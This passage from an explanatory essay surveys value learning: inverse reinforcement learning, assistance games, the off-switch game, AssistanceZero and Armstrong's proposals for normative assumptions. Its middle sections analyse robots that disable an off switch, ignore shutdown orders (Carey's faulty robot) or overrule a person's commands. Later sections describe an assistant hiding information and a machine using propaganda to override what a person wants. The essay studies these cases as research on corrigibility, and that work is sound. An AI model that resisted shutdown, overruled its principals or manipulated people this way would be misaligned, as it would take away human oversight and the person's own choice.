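The mismatch measures how far her beliefs about where an action leads are from the truth, and it is at most 2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 90 times the mismatch. If she thinks an unlocked door is a wall, the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180. But no two plans can differ in value by more than 20 here, so the formula is useful only for much smaller mistakes.

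Their more useful example is a woman who wants coffee and much prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She hasn't noticed that some of the buildings in her way are unlocked and that she could walk through them. In the first of three neighbourhoods, she can reach both places by the street, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard that she could enter only through an unlocked building, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the buildings are unlocked sees her choose the restaurant two times out of three and concludes that she prefers it.

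A program that inferred only her reward made this mistake with high confidence. One that inferred both her reward and her construal got her preference right, because all three trips make sense if she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the buildings. This inference required assuming that her taste and construal stayed the same across neighbourhoods, and that she planned well given her construal.

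Rane and colleagues also showed the trips to 100 people as routes through coloured mazes. Seventy of them correctly inferred the preference in this case, compared with 98 or 99 in the three easier ones. A revised version of the paper under the same title (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) compares the two programs with these judgements. The correlation was 0.97 for the program that considered construals and 0.76 for the other. These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only four cases, but the difference in the hard case is clear without them.

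It is debatable whether the woman lacks a concept. She knows what an unlocked building is and hasn't noticed that these are unlocked, so a false belief would explain her behaviour equally well. The observer's map in the example also contains everything that matters, and she plans with a simpler version of it. The reverse case, where the observer's map is the simpler one, is harder. Suppose the umbrella woman distinguishes drizzle from a downpour and an observer has only the category "rain". Her choices on wet days will seem erratic to him, and he can't explain them by simplifying his own map. He has to add a distinction to it, and inferring her construal gives him no way to find that distinction.

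### Values that behaviour never shows

Even an observer who interprets every action correctly will see only a small part of what someone cares about. A machine must therefore predict most of a person's values from the few that her behaviour reveals, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the *value generalisation problem*. Its author, for example, would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. The problem grows with the machine's abilities, because a program that chooses songs needs to know only a person's taste in music, while a more powerful machine could bring about things that nobody has yet encountered.

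Statistics can help in some cases. A music service can use the choices of people with similar tastes to predict whether a person will like an unfamiliar band. But nobody has records of how people respond to an unprecedented catastrophe, and many of a person's values depend on circumstances that few others share.

The paper's solution uses its idea that many of a person's values follow from a few basic ones. Its author has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because nearly everyone cares about health and scorpions threaten it. He suggests calculating the value of an outcome as

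value = how much she likes it for itself + the difference it makes to other things she values

Suppose that Miriam gets a flu vaccination, which she does not enjoy for its own sake. If flu is as bad as −100 for her and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 2%, then being vaccinated is worth

0.02 × (−100) − 0.10 × (−100) = 8

An ordinary reward function could record the 8 but not the reason for it. A machine using it would keep arranging vaccinations after a new strain of flu had made the vaccine useless. A machine that represented the reason would calculate that vaccination was now worth nothing to someone who knew this, and could look for other ways to keep her from getting ill. The author knew of no method that represented values this way when inferring rewards from behaviour.

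The proposal can extend an interpretation, but it needs one to start from. Miriam may be vaccinated because she fears the flu, because she visits a frail grandmother, or because her employer insists on it. Her arrival at the clinic fits all three reasons, but each supports different predictions about what else she wants. The confident guess about Macron's cousin likewise assumes ordinary beliefs about scorpions and an ordinary wish to stay healthy. This assumption applies the principle of humanity to a stranger, and it would fail for someone who keeps scorpions as pets.

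The paper leaves open what a machine should do when one of a person's values depends on a false belief. Suppose someone gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking and thinks the damage to her health is only 1. By her own beliefs, smoking is worth 4 to her. If the true damage is 20 by her own standards, smoking is worth −15. A machine that had inferred only a reward for smoking would help her smoke. A machine that has separated her beliefs from her desires can calculate both values, but it still needs a way to choose which one to act on.

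## Assistance games

Most people in the examples so far act as if nobody were trying to learn from them. But someone who owns a household robot usually wants it to understand her, and she can choose her actions partly to make that easier. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only she knows at the start what it is. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

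The paper raises two problems with using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful robot. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns a woman's reward function by watching her make coffee, and adopts it as its own, will want coffee for itself when it should want her to have coffee. The second is that the standard methods assume she makes her coffee as efficiently as she would alone, which is a poor way to teach. She would do better to show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot might ask her what a button on the machine does.

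At the start of the game, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. She sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how probable each value was. At every step they see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward:

R(state, her action, robot's action; θ)

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

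Games in which several players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the others may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, so we can imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

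The coordinator still has many rules to choose from at every step. With ten values of θ and five human actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids this exponential growth and also works when the human is not perfectly rational. The solution shows how well the human and the robot could do if they agreed on their policies before she learned θ. But the coordinator is imaginary, and nobody can program a person to follow the policy it assigns her.

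### Why she should teach

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Before it sees her choice, it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

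Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumes she does what is best for her at the moment infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

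For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two of her favourite leads to 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises her expected total just slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes her choice only when she is nearly indifferent.

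Teaching can matter more when there is more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid that had to learn from one journey how valuable each area was. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which revealed little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator chose the journey with the highest value of

reward along the way − η × mismatch

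The mismatch is the squared distance between the features of her journey and the features the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her reward function. The weight η measures how much she cares about teaching. In tests on 500 random reward functions, teaching led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows what teaching can achieve but not whether people teach this way.

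Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. It learned nothing from her if it assumed she acted at random. If it assumed she acted almost perfectly, many reward functions predicted the same journey, so she could not show it which one was hers.

### When a robot lets her switch it off

A robot whose fixed goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, a robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

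Suppose a robot is about to give away a woman's old coat. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Giving the coat away immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she will allow the gift only when it is worth 10 to her, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, more than either alternative.

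Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. If p is the robot's probability that she would be glad, waiting is worth

10 × p × (1 − e) − 10 × (1 − p) × e = 10 × (p − e)

Acting at once is worth 10 × (2p − 1), so when the robot leans towards acting, it should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, which means she must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot is.

| Robot's probability that she would be glad | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
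|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when they model her as noisily rational, meaning that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A robot that is certain of what she wants will defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

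Making robots more uncertain than their evidence warrants, as a safety measure, strengthens their incentive to wait but makes them less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions they can choose from. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch first, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

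In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to a long series of orders. They prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it learns her preferences from her orders and overrules her when she seems to have made a mistake. It obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

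This is good for her only if the robot has the right list of features she might care about. Suppose it can heat a room to 18, 20 or 22 degrees and assumes that her reward rises or falls steadily with temperature. Unless she seems not to care at all, it will always rate either 18 or 22 as best and overrule every order for 20. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and the extra features did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues suggest having a robot obey for a trial period while it checks how often it would have refused a first order based on its model. If it would have refused often, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying.

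Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a starker example. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. If this robot correctly learns that θ is 1, it values the action at 54 and ignores the human's order to shut down. This happens in 5% of games, and she loses 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2 to her, so she loses on average whatever she does.

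If the programmers make the robot shut down on command regardless of its calculations, she can secure an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which she could give the command. Carey concludes that the theorems about deference can't replace a working off switch. This is fair, because an off switch is mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

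### Two builders and two robots

The robot in the off-switch game also needs a planner for the human. It assumes that the better an action is for her, the less likely she is to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting can be the best choice only if this is true on average. A robot that adopted the perverse reading, that she stops good actions and allows bad ones, would never wait. She could not correct it by pressing the switch, because it would take the press as evidence that the action was good. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to orders and corrections.

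The game's solution includes a policy for the human, but that policy describes what she would do if she and the robot played the game perfectly. The robot has to assume that she follows it, so the solution does not supply the missing planner.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how much can depend on this. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1, and each wrong block earns −1.

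Suppose she wants the wide shape, to which the robot gives a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one, so a robot that assumes she builds as if alone calculates

P(wide, given side) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top, which spoils the wide shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been sure that she wanted the tall shape. So she cannot get the wide shape whatever she does, even though the robot reasons correctly from its assumption.

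A robot that expects her to teach interprets the same block differently. Someone who wants the tall shape and considers how the robot will interpret her move will put her block on top, because nobody who wanted the wide shape would do that. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the wide shape, and adds another beside it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives an optimal solution in one step whenever the actions can identify every goal and signalling does not reduce the reward.

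The robot that expects teaching can go wrong too. If she wants the tall shape and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, it will add a second block at the side and spoil the tall shape. With the same 20% probability of the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Robot assumes she builds as if alone | Robot expects her to teach |
|---|---|---|
| She builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
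| She teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to such worries by arguing that a robot that expects people to teach it gives them more control over what happens, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This holds in the example because she now has a move that leads to each shape. It is a good reason to prefer such a robot if she has time to learn how it responds, but she may get the wrong shape on her first day with it.

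Their argument also depends on very fine reasoning. The robot works out what a teacher would do by imagining that she anticipates the response of a simpler robot that occasionally slips. If the simpler robot never slipped, both of her moves in this example would be equally good for either goal, so neither would reveal which goal she has. They test the method by calculation, without human builders.

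### What interaction adds

A robot in an assistance game can ask the human a question or create a situation that helps it tell apart two explanations of her behaviour, and she has a reason to choose the action that best distinguishes them. This is an advantage over passive observation when the robot already has a roughly correct model of how she plans.

Experiments on a person can have the unwelcome effect of limiting what the person observes. In a *partially observable* assistance game, the human and the assistant can see different parts of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have given the human more information about the state.

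A helpful robot can have a reason to interfere. Suppose a robot knows that it will rain and wants to find out whether a soaking has a disutility of 5 or 10 for the umbrella woman. Carrying the umbrella today has a disutility of 4. If the robot shows her the forecast, she takes the umbrella in either case, and the robot learns nothing. If it hides the forecast and she thinks rain is 50% likely, the expected disutility of leaving the umbrella behind is 2.5 or 5, so she takes it only if the true figure is 10. The robot learns the figure from her choice, but she may get soaked, which is worse for her by 1 than carrying the umbrella. The robot could make up for this loss by using what it learned when it packs her bag on later days. If she could tell the robot how much she minds a soaking, it would have no need to hide the forecast, provided that it understood her and had reason to believe her.

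That proviso limits what interaction can add, because the robot's assumption that she wants it to understand her is already a claim about her desires. The designers build this claim into the game by giving both players the same reward. They also assume that she knows θ, at least well enough to act on it. The woman who plans to eat at the vegetarian café and ends up with a doughnut may sincerely try to teach a robot what she wants, then teach it something different when she reaches the doughnut shop.

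### Lanterns and triangles

Lewis studied a similar game in his book *Convention* (1969). The sexton of a church in Boston can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, but Paul Revere, who will ride to warn people, cannot. The sexton hangs one lantern in the belfry for land and two for sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, so each man follows this one only because he expects the other to. As an assistance game, the sexton is the human, the troops' route is θ, and hanging the lanterns matters only as a signal.

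Truthfulness, one of Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl, is a larger-scale convention of this sort. People keep to it because everyone benefits if everyone does. The block-builders' code has the same structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare it to a *Schelling focal point*, a solution that stands out to both players, as noon does when two people have to guess a time to meet. One code stands out because of what the builder would do alone, whereas a lantern has no natural connection to land.

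A convention in Lewis's sense depends on what people expect of one another and on their wanting to coordinate. An interpreter who recognises a convention has therefore already attributed beliefs and desires. He can then use truthfulness to work out what Karl's words mean, but not to find out whether Karl wants to coordinate.

Perhaps a machine could learn a convention by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds without a common language. The human's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her action. Learning is difficult because there are so many possible conventions. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

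They give fast learning rules that bring the average reward close to at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture about hard computational problems is false. The human must also follow a learning rule that seldom changes her code, so that the assistant can keep up. The guarantee assumes that her preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, so it does not cover an assistant that gradually changes what she wants.

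For a radical interpreter, the most important assumption is that the assistant sees the reward after every round. It can then learn which response to each of the person's signals earns the most reward, without assuming anything about how she reasons. The assumption is reasonable for a recommendation system with a reliable measure of success, but Lewis's interpreter has no such measure of how well things are going for Karl. If the assistant had to estimate the reward from the person's smile or thanks, it would need a planner again.

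Davidson's later work also adds a second person to the account. When Kurt says "Es regnet", the rain is only one cause of his saying it, along with the clouds, the light that reaches his eyes and the activity in his nerves. Davidson argued that we can pick out the rain as what Kurt is talking about only because someone else responds to it too, and each notices the other's response. He called this *triangulation*, since lines drawn from the two speakers to the causes of their responses meet at the rain. Triangulation also gives the speakers a use for the idea of error, because when one says "Es regnet" and the other disagrees, at least one is wrong about something they share.

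An assistance game has the same three corners: a human, a robot, and a world to which both respond. However, the designers decide in advance how the robot divides up that world and what each value of θ means. Carey's faulty robot watches the same events as the human and may learn the right value of θ, but it attaches the opposite meaning to that value. Two people in this position could discover that they were using a word differently, whereas the robot can change only its probability for θ, which was already correct. Milli and colleagues' trial period is a small step towards triangulation, because the robot treats repeated disagreement as a sign that its own categories are wrong.

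### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for very small problems, often with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. A player sees the outline of a house and builds it from blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the outline. They share a reward, which rises by 1 for every correct change to the blocks and falls by 1 for every wrong one.

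A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the player will do next, and a search program uses both to compare plans. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

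To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player who behaved like a real one. They compared several models with recordings of five people. In this table, a lower prediction error is better:

| Model of the player | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy rationality | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Planning with AlphaZero, a game-playing program | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
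| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The first two models assume that players are good at getting what they want and predict real players badly. This is strong evidence against using noisy rationality as a planner for a task this long. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which predicts people's actions almost as well as imitation does and builds about as fast as people do.

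Real players then tested the assistant by each building the same house several times with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated it 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate such a helper. With the first assistant, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the others like them, so it was interpreting the correction as evidence about the whole plan.

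These are the best results so far for an assistance game with real people. They depend on a planner that Laidlaw and colleagues could learn because they had assigned each player a house to build, and so knew the goal behind every recorded action. Nobody can assign a person her values in this way and then record how she pursues them.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same approach to train chatbots. A language model would play a person with a task hidden from the assistant, and a second model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to make bad work look good, since the judge would be given the task. But the assistant would learn to interpret the simulated person, and how well it understood real people would depend on how closely they resembled the simulation.

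## Proposals for the missing normative assumptions

An observer who cannot assign people their goals needs another source of assumptions about them. Any proposal has to rule out the three readings that simplicity could not: that a person would act this way whatever she wanted (indifferent), that she wants only to do exactly what she does (greedy), and that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and chooses badly (reversed). The assumptions a proposal uses to do this also matter, because a false one may rule out the truth as well.

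### Making the best of limited thought

One proposal keeps the assumption that people choose well but allows for the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone who buys the first decent kettle she sees may be choosing sensibly if comparing twenty would take all afternoon. On this view, which cognitive scientists call *resource rationality*, many apparent biases are the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could in theory explain many biases and indicate which planners an observer should expect.

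Resource rationality rules out the reversed reading, since picking the better option takes no more thought than picking the worse one. The greedy reading is still possible, because a woman who wants only to do what she does gets everything she wants without thinking.

The indifferent reading comes up again with habits. Suppose a café serves soup every day, along with one of five specials picked at random. A woman always orders the soup without looking at the menu. She would like one of the specials, lasagne, 8 points more than the soup, and the other four 3 points less. Looking at the menu would gain her 8 points on one day in five, or 1.6 a day on average. If the effort of looking and deciding takes away 2 points each day, she does best to order soup every day, just as she would if soup were her favourite. A robot that could check the menu for her should bring her lasagne when there is some,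 but it could not learn this from her orders.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt the proposal because they think working out which biases are efficient would be extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that the biases may have been efficient only in the environments where humans evolved, and only for evolution's goals, which are not ours. A craving for sugar was probably useful when food was scarce, so on this account the woman who stopped for a doughnut may have made no mistake, even though she wanted to eat at the vegetarian café.

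The observer could instead ask which habits are efficient for the person's own goals in the world where she grew up, but he would need to know those goals, which he is trying to find out. Resource rationality seems more useful as a source of rough expectations about planners, which an observer could combine with other evidence.

### Love or money at the poker table

Another approach looks at how a person arrives at her choices. Armstrong's *Poker example* describes a hand between Alice and Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann give the cards. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folds, so the better hand wins the money.

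She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want Bob, think that a big win would put him in a good mood, and take his confidence to mean that he has the tens. Her rewards are exactly opposite under these two interpretations, but her choice is sensible under both because her beliefs also differ.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that watching Alice for longer would settle what she wants only because we already make many assumptions about what people are like. Most people would take this approach, looking at how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. However, an agent could want Bob and yet behave in every situation like someone who wants money. We would not consider such an agent human, but we could not tell that from her behaviour.

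Alice's thinking might show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first suggests that Alice wants money and the second that she wants Bob.

This interpretation depends on the names of the variables, and changing only a label in the program can reverse the goal. The second program computes a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and it calls when the number is low. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. But if she thinks Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are bad, the same number is her chance of *losing*, and she is calling in order to win.

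Armstrong discusses this difficulty in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* and thinks the right label becomes clearer when we see how a variable connects to everything else. If the number also rises when Alice's own cards improve, or if the program corrects it after each hand according to who won, it more plausibly represents her chance of winning.

He also considers a player of the word game Codenames who has to guess which word her teammate has in mind. The teammate says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", and she picks "New York". Her model of how he associates words is wrong, and it gets worse every time she learns something new. If we looked only at this model, we could say that it correctly represents the opposite of his associations and that she is trying to lose. But if it is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, we can say that she is trying to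 win and failing. What she gets right lets us call the rest a mistake, as with Davidson's child who thinks clouds are made of wool.

Evidence of this kind can exclude the indifferent reading if Alice's brain compares outcomes before she acts. It can exclude the greedy reading if the comparison is about money or Bob and gives no score for simply acting as she does. The reversed reading is harder to exclude because the observer must get the labels right. In all three cases, the observer assumes that whatever plays this role in her thinking is what she wants.

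### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

Researchers can inspect an artificial neural network almost completely, which they cannot do with Alice's brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers asks how they might infer a network's beliefs and goals, or states that resemble them, from its computations. Philosophers have offered two main kinds of principle for determining what a state represents. Under an *information* principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. For example, a cell in the visual pathways may represent an edge because it fires when there is one. Under a *use* principle, a state represents whatever it makes the system act on.

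One experiment he describes uses both. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, a *probe*, to tell from the network's activity whether a square held a black or white piece. The probe worked, so the activity carried the information. When the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited one, so it was also using the information.

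To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They could get these from the board for Othello, but a probe for goals would require examples of systems whose goals they already knew. Chalmers concludes that probing works for states that resemble beliefs but does not obviously extend to goals or probabilities.

A probe that could read only probabilities would still help with the umbrella woman, because it could separate her beliefs from her desires, as Ramsey's bets do. Like the bets, it would not rule out the reversed reading.

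Chalmers would exclude the reversed reading with a use principle, on which someone who desires a thing will do what she believes will bring it about. He thinks this is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. The principle is close to Lewis's Rationalization Principle, and here too it excludes the reversed reading by definition.

It does less to address the greedy reading, which can be tempting when researchers look inside a system. For example, researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that this feature may mark a disposition rather than a goal of flattering people, because a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone wanting to flatter them.

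Some philosophers object that a system's inner states cannot determine what it thinks about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance looks and behaves exactly like water. Someone there with the same inner states as you has beliefs about that substance rather than water. Chalmers replies that an interpreter can take the surroundings into account, or can describe the belief as being about "the clear liquid around here". That reply seems good enough for a machine that has to bring someone a glass of water. The machine's lack of access to that person's brain is a much bigger problem.

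### Judgements that people already share

People interpret one another without examining each other's brains, and they agree far more often than chance would explain about whether someone is angry or whether drinking has impaired his judgement. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a friend who gets drunk and knocks over someone's dresser. If we assume that the friend is always rational, he must have wanted to knock it over, which nobody believes. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He suggests extracting the assumptions that people already use and giving them to the machine.

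Armstrong argues that a machine with the shared assumptions could use them to interpret anyone, whereas learning one person's values would give it little information about another's. He also thinks the assumptions partly define human values, so the machine has nothing to discover until it has them.

Armstrong has proposed using regret and emotion as evidence in this way. Suppose a machine assumes that choices people regret were usually mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that on the indifferent and greedy readings, a person always does as well as she can by her own reward function, while on the anti-greedy reading she falls short at every step. A woman who regrets the doughnut but not the umbrella therefore fits none of these readings. Her regret also rules out the reverse of a sensible account of her, on which she should regret the umbrella and be pleased about the doughnut.

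This one modest assumption yields a lot, but it is often wrong in particular cases, since people regret sensible bets they lost and get used to jobs that make them unhappy.

Armstrong's more ambitious proposal starts from partial preferences, or *proto-preferences*. A proto-preference is a person's mental model of a real or hypothetical situation, together with labels marking some of the possible actions or outcomes as better than others. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't want to smoke, have the same form. The machine would first find a person's proto-preferences and then combine them in a way that respects her views about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast episode about his research agenda, presents the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The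 machine does most of the inferring, and people supply the assumptions, definitions and method.

This avoids the theorem, because two people who behave identically can have different models in their heads. Armstrong acknowledges that it needs the normative assumption that these labels, once combined, are what the person really wants.

In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one critic objects that Armstrong has only moved the problem, because the assumptions people use to interpret each other are also hidden in their brains, and behaviour reveals them no better than it reveals desires. Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the proto-preferences, but he thinks both are possible.

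The critic then raises more practical difficulties. When a woman imagines how her sister would feel about a long drive, she uses a small model of her sister in her head, which has its own labels. The machine must not mistake those for the woman's labels. Her models also suit her own senses and abilities, so a machine that used them to compare thousands of strange plans would reach cases where they don't work. The critic also expects that most neuroscientists would say they could not find such models in a brain within ten years. Even so, the critic felt more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

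Armstrong answers the point about strange plans with the example of a person who thinks, "If someone is drowning, I should help them." The machine can treat this as a strong preference in clear cases and a weaker one in doubtful cases, where her preferences about her preferences matter more. He also expects the thought to have two parts, that somebody should help and that she should get the credit. A machine that detected both would try to enable her to save the drowning person, and would save them itself only if she couldn't.

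### When a machine can change the evidence

All the evidence in Armstrong's proposals, including regret, comes from someone the machine may be able to influence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's policy covers everything she would do, even after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. They say a machine *overrides* her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that function badly.

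A machine could do this even if it thought that she almost certainly still wanted what she had wanted before. Suppose that honest help is worth 10 to her. Propaganda could make her pursue something that is very easy to get. The machine gives a 99% probability to the reading on which her desires stay the same, and on this reading the result would be worth 9.5. It gives 1% to the reading on which she wants whatever she now pursues, and on that one the result would be worth 100. The expected value of the propaganda is

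0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4

which is more than 10. So it is not always enough for a normative assumption to make a bad reading improbable. If the reading promises enough reward, the machine may act on it anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept an awkward consequence of the definition of overriding. If the woman makes mistakes, a machine that leaves her alone also counts as overriding her reward function, because it lets her serve that function badly. They say their formalism does not yet capture a person's mental integrity or her right to decide for herself.

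### Judgements in written text

Language models might be an easier source of shared judgements. People have written down an enormous number of opinions about what others want and where they go wrong, and a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce many of them. Its answer to a question about the friend and the dresser would almost certainly be that he was drunk and didn't mean to do it. Lang and Forré's proposal to use foundation models to represent what raters have in mind depends on a similar hope.

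A machine that relied on these answers would rarely choose one of the three bad readings, because people rarely write them down. Armstrong's argument that text is only more behaviour does not refute this approach, but it does mean that the approach depends on a normative assumption. The designers decide to treat the model's answers as *judgements about* people, which seems reasonable, but a machine starting from nothing would have no basis for treating them as anything except more human behaviour.

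The answers can be only about as good as the opinions they come from. The model will probably have any blind spot that people share. When people disagree, as Americans and Indians did when they explained the same behaviour, the answer may depend on the wording of the question. Chalmers also cites evidence that language models often give false accounts of why they themselves said something, and he calls it somewhat questionable that, in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude itself interpreted the features. Using a language model to interpret people is less circular, but someone still has to check its interpretations, and so far the only standard available is human judgement.

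### Charity as a computer program

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes MetaEthical.AI, June Ku's attempt to write a complete theory of interpretation as code. Like Lewis, she starts from all the physical facts. She assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

For each brain, the machine looks for a *decision algorithm*, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. It has to meet three conditions:

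- its parts correspond to the brain's causal processes, so that one state leads to another in both (isomorphism)
- it gives the shortest description of the person's behaviour (compression)
- it makes her as coherent and as good at pursuing her ends as possible (charity)

The machine then works out what her thoughts are about. Her sense data refer to their own occurrence, and her other thoughts get their content from their logical and causal connections to the sense data.

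Charity excludes the indifferent reading, on which the woman's preferences have no effect on what she does, and the reversed reading, on which they have the wrong effect. It does not exclude the greedy reading, on which she wants only to do what she does, because on that reading she succeeds perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that compression can't be relied on to exclude it either. The remaining assumption, isomorphism, excludes the greedy reading if her brain has a state that makes her avoid getting wet and no separate state for each thing she does, because the reading then does not match her brain's structure.

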